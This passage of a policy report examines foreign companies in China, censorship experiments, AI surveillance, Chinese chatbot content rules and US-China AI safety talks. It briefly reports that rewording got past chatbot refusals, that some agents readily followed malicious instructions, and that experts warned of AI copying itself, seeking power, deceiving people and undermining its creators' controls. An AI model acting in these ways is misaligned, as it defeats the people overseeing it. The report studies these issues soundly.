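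Microsoft stayed in China. Smith told the hearing that in December 2005 the company shut down the blog of Zhao Jing, a Chinese writer, after an informal request from officials, and at first removed it for readers everywhere. Its search engine, Bing, was the only major foreign one still available in China when Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) compared it with Chinese rivals. The study used searches that should always return results, such as one for pages containing either "microsoft" or a sensitive phrase, so an empty page meant the phrase had triggered censorship. It found more than 60,000 censorship rules across eight search platforms. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Bing also restricted more websites on average.

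This is the most direct evidence against the companies' prediction, because it compares a foreign service with its main Chinese competitor under the same government. It weakens the idea that foreign-owned services censor less, but it doesn't show that Chinese users would know more if Bing left. Foreign companies may have reason to censor more, since they have fewer friends in government to protect them if they fail to block something, though Citizen Lab did not test that explanation.

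LinkedIn, the professional network, launched a Chinese version in 2014. Its chief executive, Jeff Weiner, said that the company opposed censorship but that staying away would deny Chinese professionals contact with colleagues abroad. Users gained that contact for some years. In 2021 LinkedIn hid several American journalists' profiles from users in China. That October it announced it would close the Chinese version, citing tougher compliance requirements. LinkedIn replaced it with a jobs app that had no way to share posts, and shut that app in August 2023.

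Apple had more to lose, because it sold and made its phones in China. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued in 2017 that staying out changes nothing, and hoped the restrictions would ease. That year Apple removed hundreds of apps for virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round the firewall, because Beijing now required a licence for them. In 2018 it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and stored the encryption keys in China. In 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store after the CAC, the internet regulator, ordered it to.

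Apple's customers did get secure phones and, for a while, a way to share files that censors could not easily block. In 2022 some people used AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby phones, to pass on protest slogans. That November Apple limited how long phones in China could accept files from strangers, a change it later made worldwide. Cook had hoped that restrictions would ease, but they had not.

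Foreign AI assistants have mostly stayed out of China. As of late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer their chatbots on the mainland, partly by their own choice. Any that did would be subject to the filing and censorship rules described earlier. Entry now involves arrangements like the one Apple planned, in which the foreign company supplies the device and a Chinese company, already subject to the censorship rules, supplies the model that answers questions. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI for iPhones sold in China.

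### What happens when access is free

All these companies assumed that people would use better access to information if they had it. The economists Yuyu Chen of Peking University and David Yang tested this by giving Beijing students free, uncensored internet access for 18 months and tracking what they read and believed. They published the results in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), but the detailed figures below are from their 2018 draft.

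They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, most of them at one of the country's most elite. They set aside the 331 who already used tools to bypass the firewall and divided the others at random:

| Free access tool | Encouragement to read foreign news | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 185 |
| No | Yes | 328 |
| Yes | No | 313 |
| Yes | Yes | 650 |

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters describing blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from the domestic press. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 a time by answering quiz questions whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. To test whether the newsletters alone changed anyone's views, the study gave some students the encouragement without the tool, and found no change.

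Only 55 per cent of the students who got the tool without encouragement ever activated it, while 86 per cent of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Those who used the tool spent over an hour a day on foreign websites, including Google and YouTube, but almost no time on foreign news.

The best explanation Chen and Yang considered was that students did not expect to learn much from foreign news. They had rarely read it, so they had no reason to change their minds. Ignorance was not the main obstacle, because students already knew about censorship and telling them about foreign news sites made little difference. Fear probably wasn't either, because a payment of $2.50 would be unlikely to persuade a frightened student to visit a banned newspaper.

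This suggests that opening a channel isn't enough. It also explains how a firewall can work even if some people get past it. The government doesn't need to stop every determined reader if most people never look for blocked information.

### What encouragement changed

The paid quizzes had an effect that lasted after the payments stopped. Students who received both the tool and encouragement read the *New York Times* for an average of 3.4 minutes a week more than those who received the tool alone. That average includes students who never switched the tool on. For comparison, Chen and Yang note that paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes. When the free subscription ended, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

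Their views changed a good deal. Compared with students who had not been reading foreign news, they:

- answered about 0.9 more questions correctly in a seven-question quiz on recent censored events;
- predicted economic growth 0.9 percentage points lower, with money riding on their accuracy;
- rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale;
- were more likely to say that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change;
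- were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate school abroad, from a base of 21 per cent.

These results support the case for engagement. They show that demand for uncensored news is low, but that modest encouragement can raise it for at least a year. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." The results also support one step in Clinton's argument, since students who became better informed also became more critical of the state.

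But the students did not become more likely to protest or to vote in local elections, and instead planned to leave China. The news that changed their minds came from a site the firewall blocked, and a licensed service such as Google.cn would have had to hide it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for tools that bypass censorship, and for foreign newspapers that promote themselves to Chinese readers, than for running a censored service inside the country.

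The information also did not spread far by itself. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang estimated that giving every student the tool would raise the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, by only 3 percentage points, and that adding encouragement would bring the share to 98 per cent. Their simulation does not include a government crackdown, which they warn would probably follow anything on that scale.

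The students were not typical of urban residents. At the main university 22 per cent already paid for a way round the firewall, against roughly 5 per cent of urban residents in a 2015 survey. Chen and Yang think the effects could be larger or smaller among elite students than elsewhere. Such students are curious and good with technology, which might make the effects larger. But they were also better informed to begin with and had more to gain from the existing system, which might make them smaller. Within the sample, the effects were larger among students from poorer families and those whose parents were not party members. The low interest in foreign news probably generalises better than the changes in political attitudes, since it appeared even among young people with the time, skill and education to look for it. The changes in attitudes are harder to extend to factory workers or pensioners.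 The experiment also ended in April 2017, before Apple removed its VPN apps.

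## Has AI loosened or strengthened political control, and what part did foreign partners play?

Foreign internet companies mostly affected what people in China could read. AI has also changed what the state can see, and chatbots raise the question of how they will answer political questions. The best evidence is on facial recognition, because Chinese police buy it through public contracts that researchers can count and compare with records of protest.

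### Protest and police purchases

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether AI and autocratic government strengthen each other. One of the four economists was David Yang, who had also run the internet experiment with Beijing students. They combined three sets of records:

- 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China that news media reported between 2014 and 2020;
- nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that public security agencies signed with facial recognition firms;
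- the software that 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms had registered with the industry ministry.

One study found that police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. It compared quarters within the same prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number typically varies), police AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer new officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks.

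This pattern alone doesn't show that protest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have more disputes and also more money for equipment. So the economists used the weather, which affects protest but which neither police nor protesters control. Thunder or heavy rain can keep people at home on a day when others elsewhere in China are protesting. They used an algorithm to select the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, and then looked only at the unrest predicted from the weather. Purchases still rose, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

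The method fails if weather affects police budgets other than through unrest, for example by ruining a harvest. Controlling for local income and government revenue barely changed the result, which is reassuring. But weather predicted unrest well only in combination with protests elsewhere on the same day, so the result depends heavily on that combination.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where police already owned more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

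unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × (weather × AI already bought) + other factors

In their simplest version, *a* was 0.92 and *b* was −0.23. With an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, it raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Where police had also bought cameras, this effect fell by at least half. Cameras without AI software made no clear difference.

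Unlike the weather, the stock of AI depended on local governments' choices, and a government that buys facial recognition may also be better run or more repressive in other ways. The economists therefore looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect on protest. The result for police AI also held when they accounted for police hiring. These checks make it likely that police AI itself suppressed some protest, though the estimate is not very precise. The simplest version is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level, while versions that control for population are significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

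Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers. Firms with police contracts also did better than firms with contracts from other public bodies in equally restless places, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. The likely reason is that police contracts gave firms access to data on a scale few private customers could offer. One 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

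AI has strengthened political control, at least through facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues don't think, however, that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They measured protest, and people who stay at home because a camera might recognise them may be as angry as before. Deterring them is still a loss for political liberalisation, because freedom of association includes being able to attend a protest.

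### Selling surveillance abroad

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched company websites and news reports, starting from a Carnegie Endowment bibliography, and found 1,636 international deals for facial recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Chinese companies made more AI deals per country with autocracies and weak democracies than with mature democracies, while American companies did the reverse. Among the world's 100 largest economies, autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones, compared with 1.6 and 2.4 for mature democracies. Wealth explains some of this, because mature democracies tend to be richer, so the economists controlled for income and distance and compared AI with other advanced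 exports such as robotics. AI was the only advanced technology that China sold disproportionately to less democratic countries. The difference in the chance of a sale was about 22 percentage points for Chinese AI and close to zero for American AI.

The timing of purchases suggests that autocracies and weak democracies bought Chinese facial recognition in response to protest. They were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, and purchases did not rise before the unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases of American AI.

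The quality of elections tended to fall afterwards in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese AI during unrest. The economists who found this do not claim that the AI caused the decline, since a ruler who wants more control may both buy cameras and rig elections. They found a similar but less certain decline among such countries that bought American AI. They also report that only one of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese AI in turbulent years became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

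The data on these deals come mostly from public announcements, and an American company might not announce a sale to a dictatorship. When the economists left American exports out of the comparison, China still stood out.

Neither study measures foreign engagement with China. The data don't include whose chips a police system used, where its engineers trained or who invested in the firm, so they can't show whether Chinese police would have had less facial recognition if foreigners had stayed away. The finding about police data suggests that much of the industry's advantage came from the Chinese state, which no foreign partner could have replaced. The export study does bear on Clinton's old argument, since trade can evidently spread tools of repression too. The study quotes Lawrence Summers, Clinton's Treasury secretary, who said in 1999 that the best way to encourage democracy was to bring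 countries into the global marketplace.

### American companies and Chinese policing

The main source on foreign involvement is an Associated Press investigation, reported in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). The investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, classified government blueprints, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. Kang concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years. German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold equipment, but American firms were by far the biggest suppliers.

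Much of the work was for the Golden Shield, a programme to digitise China's police that also covered internet censorship. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the programme's second phase. Huadi's blueprint included the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule". That summer, IBM cited deadly riots in Xinjiang in a pamphlet that offered Chinese officials technology to prevent trouble before it started.

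One IBM product shows how a partner can keep a foreign company's know-how after the partnership ends. In 2011 IBM acquired i2, a program that police use to find links between people, and licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai firm, to sell it to Chinese police. Landasoft supplied it to police in Xinjiang for several years, according to Kang, although IBM has no record of a sale to the region's public security bureau. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. By 2015 Landasoft was selling its own software, and leaked emails and records indicate that it had copied this software from i2.

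That software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system behind mass detention in Xinjiang. The platform combined police records with other data, labelled people with terms such as "studied abroad" and helped officials calculate risk scores. In one week of 2017 it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. They also detained Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist, after the system flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan.

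The technology was often poor. Engineers had to fix a bug that had wrongly labelled hundreds of people high-risk, and one former officer found that cameras regularly misidentified people. But commanders told police that "computers cannot lie", and many officers were afraid to question the lists. So the platform increased repression partly because officials treated its output as an order.

Other companies supplied components. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems, until US sanctions stopped them. In 2019 Dell advertised an AI laptop with "all-race recognition" on its official WeChat account. Oracle and Microsoft software ran in Xinjiang's police and data systems during the crackdown.

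The companies mostly reply that they obeyed the law. IBM described any dealings with Chinese agencies as "old, stale interactions" and said it could not control how anyone used old systems. It has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015 and ended its relationship with Huadi in 2019. Nvidia said it makes no surveillance systems and does not work with Chinese police. Microsoft found no evidence that it had knowingly sold technology to the military or police for the Golden Shield updates. Legal compliance is an easy standard to meet here, because the American ban on selling police equipment to China dates from the aftermath of Tiananmen and doesn't cover many newer or general-purpose products. Four lawyers told the Associated Press that some of the sales might have breached at least the spirit of the export laws, which the companies deny.

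China would probably have built the system without foreign help, but later and less well. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Kang that China's own capability had been "close to zero". Xinjiang engineers said they preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign software, because it performed better and fitted the American systems they already had. But the party had begun planning the Golden Shield soon after 1989, for its own reasons, and Chinese suppliers have replaced some of the American technology since sales slowed in 2019. So foreign companies were most useful to the police in the early years, when refusing to sell would have made the most difference.

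Foreign companies sold an idea as well as equipment. Since the attacks of September 2001, American companies had been marketing software to their own government on the promise that enough data would reveal a plot in advance. A former Xinjiang police official told Kang, "These concepts all came from the West." If he is right, engagement passed on the norm that police should predict trouble and act before it happens. That norm spread more easily than the ones foreign diplomats were promoting in human rights dialogues, partly because it suited the party.

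### The Cisco lawsuit

In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, in a US federal court. They alleged that Cisco had tailored Golden Shield technology for Beijing, knowing that the police would use it to track, detain and torture believers. By the end, the plaintiffs were 12 Chinese nationals and one American, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

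The Associated Press's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) describes a 2008 Cisco presentation in which the company claimed its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. Other presentations called such material a "threat". Cisco "vigorously disputes" the allegations and said the case could invite lawsuits against American companies merely for legally exporting off-the-shelf goods.

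The case turned on whether victims could sue at all. The Alien Tort Statute, passed in 1789, lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law, but it doesn't say which violations a person may sue for. In 2004 the Supreme Court left judges a little room to decide this. A district court dismissed the Falun Gong case, but an appeals court revived it in 2023. According to Human Rights in China's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options*, the appeals judges thought the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Cisco knowingly gave substantial help to the abuses.

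The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for a six-to-three majority that courts may not create new grounds for suing under the statute. She reasoned that such cases affect foreign policy and that the power to create new grounds belongs to Congress. The court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows victims to sue torturers but not people who merely assist in torture. The Justice Department had supported Cisco.

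No court ever tried the allegations against Cisco, so the judgment did not clear the company of them. David Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, complained in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said in her dissent that the majority had closed the courts to virtually every future victim who relied on the statute.

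As a result, a Chinese victim can no longer use this statute to win damages from an American supplier for helping the police. Export controls remain, and Congress could pass a new law, but both depend on the government. The Associated Press found that Republican and Democratic administrations had encouraged American companies' sales to China even while activists warned about how the police were using the products.

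### University partnerships with SenseTime and iFlytek

Foreign universities offered Chinese AI companies research and prestige. In 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) formed an AI alliance with SenseTime, a facial recognition company whose founder, Tang Xiao'ou, had earned his doctorate there. The same year MIT's computer science laboratory signed a five-year agreement with iFlytek, a speech recognition company. Both companies also sold to police. Human Rights Watch had reported in 2017 that iFlytek supplied police in Xinjiang with equipment for collecting voice samples.

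In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added both companies to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it, because of their role in the repression in Xinjiang. MIT said it would review its relationships with listed companies, and ended the iFlytek agreement in early 2020.

Defenders of such partnerships usually argue that academics publish their results, so a sponsor learns little that a competitor couldn't read. That argument is reasonable for basic research but weaker where the sponsor also gains recruits, informal advice or a famous university's name to show to customers. It's unclear how much SenseTime or iFlytek gained in these ways. If Beraja and colleagues are right about facial recognition, access to police data probably helped SenseTime's products more than its link with MIT did. MIT gained no obvious influence over what either company sold to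 the police. Whether a university should refuse such money even if refusing changes nothing is a separate, moral question.

### What a chatbot may say

Chinese law holds the provider of a public chatbot responsible for what the chatbot generates. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises the rules. Under measures that the CAC and other agencies issued in 2023, AI services must reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". The authorities can ask for access to training data and to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Before a public launch, the provider must submit a filing that includes documentation and a security assessment, and the service then goes into a central register.

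Technical standards turn these duties into tests. Besides the question bank described earlier, developers need a set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't comply by making its chatbot silent on politics. The model has to discuss approved subjects in an acceptable way, and users may notice this control less easily than a refusal.

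Remler concludes that China governs AI for political control, not for safety in the Western sense. He is right about the content rules, but he goes too far in ruling out safety, because party leaders have also listed AI alongside food safety and biosecurity.

For a paper published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

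Pan and Xu's tests in both Chinese and English help explain why. Censors have already removed much from the Chinese internet, so any model that learns from Chinese text might pick up the gaps without anyone intending it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between languages, which suggests that developers' deliberate choices, and the rules behind them, mattered more than the training text. Some of the models they tested are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

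Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI, got a much higher figure in January 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model refused about 85 per cent of the company's 1,360 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China. Promptfoo chose its prompts to provoke refusals, so this doesn't contradict Pan and Xu. The refusals were easy to get round by rewording a question, so the training behind them was fairly crude.

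In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. This ratio is more open to dispute than a count of refusals, because the centre belongs to a government that competes with China and someone has to judge which narratives are misleading. But the result is in the same direction as Pan and Xu's finding on accuracy.

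Censorship also depends on where the model runs. When DeepSeek's own app became popular in early 2025, users sometimes saw it write an answer about a sensitive subject and then delete it, because a separate filter was checking the output. Someone who downloads the weights avoids this filter but still gets any refusals and slanted answers that the developer trained into the model. The US centre ran downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results cannot be due to DeepSeek's app.

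A heavily censored model can still be easy to misuse. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models.

### Do open weights loosen control?

The optimistic view is that a company gives up control of a model when it releases the weights. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, trained DeepSeek's R1 further on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that China censors. It published the result as R1 1776, which would discuss those subjects.

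Remler argues the opposite, that open release extends the party's reach because its ideology travels with the model into foreign software. He also argues that the models align more closely with the party's ideology with every new release. He notes that in 2023 Chinese military commentators likewise worried that Western models could subtly influence Chinese users.

Both accounts are right about what is possible, but they differ on what most users do. Retraining takes skill and money, and a business that wants a cheap model to summarise invoices has no reason to care how it answers questions about Tiananmen, so it will probably use the model unmodified. If the business later builds a history tutor on the same model, the omissions will carry over. Many of the students in Chen and Yang's study likewise never activated their free tool for getting round the firewall.

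Open weights loosen political control slightly inside China. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public, so a programmer who privately retrains a model and runs it at home does not have to register it, and gains a source of political information that works offline. But anyone who offers the retrained model to the Chinese public has to register it and pass the tests, which Perplexity's version would fail. For now, open weights do more for people outside China who want an uncensored Chinese model than for the much larger number of people inside who use an approved chatbot.

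## Has contact with foreign researchers opened a debate on AI risk in China?

Chinese scientists openly debate whether AI could escape human control, even though Chinese chatbots avoid discussing the Tiananmen killings. Foreign researchers have encouraged that debate for years, mostly through unofficial meetings, but it is less clear how much of it they started.

### How the unofficial talks work

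The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks let experts try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability", and that officials can then adopt or ignore those ideas. He thinks this helps because officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies. His colleague Ryan Hass calls progress "very jagged" and says some meetings seem to produce none.

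Other talks bring in different people. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing between former officials, academics, think tank staff and people from industry. "Track 1.5" talks add serving officials. Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, an American organisation, joined one in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

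Private exchanges can be much blunter than the published texts. A participant in one set of talks told DefenseScoop (2024) that, in a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a 75 per cent safety level. When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he replied, "what's the cost of that? One dead American?" The participant wasn't sure whether the official was joking.

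It is harder to find out who pays for the talks. Edelman and Hass discuss seven years of talks but don't mention money. The digital economy agreement names its convenors, the National Committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund, but they may not be the funders. Funding matters because a sponsor can influence who attends and what they discuss.

Western AI companies joined some of the early meetings. DailyAI, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state-backed bodies in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, brokered the talks. The Western companies' main Chinese competitors, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not attend. The participants published little about the outcome.

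Companies have reasons to be guarded at such meetings. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warns that participants could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what their own side can do.

The talks have come to cover more subjects, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and INHR, another organiser of unofficial talks, began the first discussions between Chinese and Western experts on AI and biological security. Concordia, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and takes part in some of these meetings, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024.

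### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Their main products are public statements:

- In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems: copying themselves without permission, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people.
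- In Venice that September, they called for safety frameworks, global research funding and coordination between national regulators. The text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* would require developers to show their own authorities that a system won't cross the red lines. It suggests that countries could make market access depend on compliance.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that others can verify and for research into systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had treated the dangers as mostly in the future, but this one warned that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' controls.

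The signatories in Shanghai included Andrew Yao, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the meeting as a sign of growing agreement among leading experts. But Concordia's chief executive signed the statement, and people who accept an invitation to a meeting on AI safety are likely to be worried already. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what most Chinese scientists think.

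On the same trip, Hinton also met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Hinton told the vice minister that AI must remain under human control. The official summaries don't show which dangers they discussed or whether Hinton changed anyone's mind.

### How much the debate has grown

Concordia keeps a database of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety. It counted about seven a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60, according to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the notes to a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast's American host, Nathan Labenz, spent two weeks in China that July. The notes describe a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" of papers a month, but the rise from Concordia's 2023 average is seven- or eightfold.

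Some of that increase would have happened anyway as AI research expanded, and we can't tell from a raw count whether safety's share of the field grew. Concordia's count of research groups is more informative. It includes groups with at least one researcher who has been the anchor author of three or more such papers. Between May and December 2024, the number of groups rose from 11 to 24 while the number of papers published each month stayed steady, which suggests that more researchers were making safety their main subject. Most of the new groups were at universities, though the number at private companies rose from two to five.

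New institutions have followed. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments set up AI safety laboratories in 2024, although six months later the Shanghai one had published no news of its work. In July 2026, Tsinghua's College of AI opened an AI safety hub, which plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the share of forums on AI safety and governance nearly doubled in 2024 and then levelled off. Concordia counted 10 such forums out of 133 in 2023, 15 out of 107 in 2024, and 16 in 2025. But the subject became more prominent in the main program. In 2025 CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, ran the conference's first plenary session on safety, and in 2026 Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his keynote to it. The Zhongguancun Forum, a conference also backed by ministries, had no session on safety or governance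 in 2023 or 2024. These figures partly reflect what the state is willing to host, so they are weaker evidence of what scientists want to discuss.

### What Chinese policy experts argue

Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Three younger scholars set out more detailed positions that May, when Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to restart official talks on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises their arguments.

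Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings, objects to describing AI as a race. She thinks the idea gives developers an incentive to neglect safety and makes each side more suspicious of the other. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as exchanges on how to test models and a way to notify the other side of an accident. She also worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

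In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes extending the agreement to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules for assessing risks. He doesn't expect a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems, so he wants China and the United States to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is the most direct about American influence. She supports exchanges on accident reports, testing and deepfake detection if both sides contribute. But she says China won't accept "being folded passively into" frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using security as a reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers, and wants developing countries to help make the rules.

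Cai objects to who writes the rules, but she agrees with Western researchers about many of the dangers. But Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported around the time of the first official talks in 2024 that most Chinese experts cared more about export controls and China's right to develop AI. Some also thought that China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States, so American lectures on safety made little sense to them.

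Chinese experts also disagree about the dangers of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, the engineer Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that an AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control.

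### Did foreign contact cause it?

Chinese safety research grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the Geneva meetings and the International Dialogues began the following year. The timing therefore doesn't show whether researchers became worried because foreigners talked to them, because the models had improved, or both. A science ministry committee had already called for human control of AI in 2021.

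The wording of Chinese statements gives mixed evidence. Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line in January 2024, two months before the International Dialogues published their Beijing list of five red lines, so he can't have taken the phrase from that list. But in December 2024 Chinese researchers published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, whose title closely matches the list's first item. The list may have helped make self-replication a research topic in China, although Western laboratories were also studying it.

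Citations show foreign influence more clearly. At the opening of the Tsinghua hub, Labenz saw slides that credited Western organisations, including Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, as prior work and inspiration. Speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as their models. A paper supervised by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites Guaranteed Safe AI, a Western research agenda, in its first paragraph. Policy writers also borrow from foreign work. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for narrow cooperation and adopts the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads.

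But much of this influence would survive if every joint workshop stopped, because people in China can read foreign papers without meeting the researchers who wrote them. According to Labenz, one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reports to it every day on the American safety debate. Similar ideas can also arise independently. At an event near the 2026 conference, Labenz saw a proposal to confine a model's dangerous knowledge to parts that its developer could switch off. It closely resembled work that AE Studio, an American company, and Anthropic had published that month. He thinks the two teams reached the idea independently, but this is uncertain because an earlier paper on the method had been public since 2024.

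The evidence that contact itself mattered is weaker. Concordia cited three papers from 2024 on the dangers of AI in science as strong examples of international collaboration, and they would not have existed in the same form without that collaboration. The Brookings and Tsinghua group wrote parallel glossaries of AI terms so each side could tell what the other meant. Organisers have a reason to exaggerate their achievements, but Edelman only hopes that Track 2 talks give governments better ideas than they would otherwise have, and he gives no example of a Chinese policy that the talks changed.

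China would probably have had a debate on AI risk without these meetings, because its models were improving and its leaders dislike anything they can't control. Foreign research influenced which dangers Chinese scientists studied and how they tested for them. Contact probably sped this up, especially where Chinese and foreign researchers worked together on a paper. Checkel's theory of persuasion would predict this for a new subject.

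### Is it a performance for foreigners?

Sceptics suspect that Chinese safety talk is meant to impress foreign visitors, win a place in international bodies or weaken the case for export controls. If so, the talk should be most prominent when foreigners are listening.

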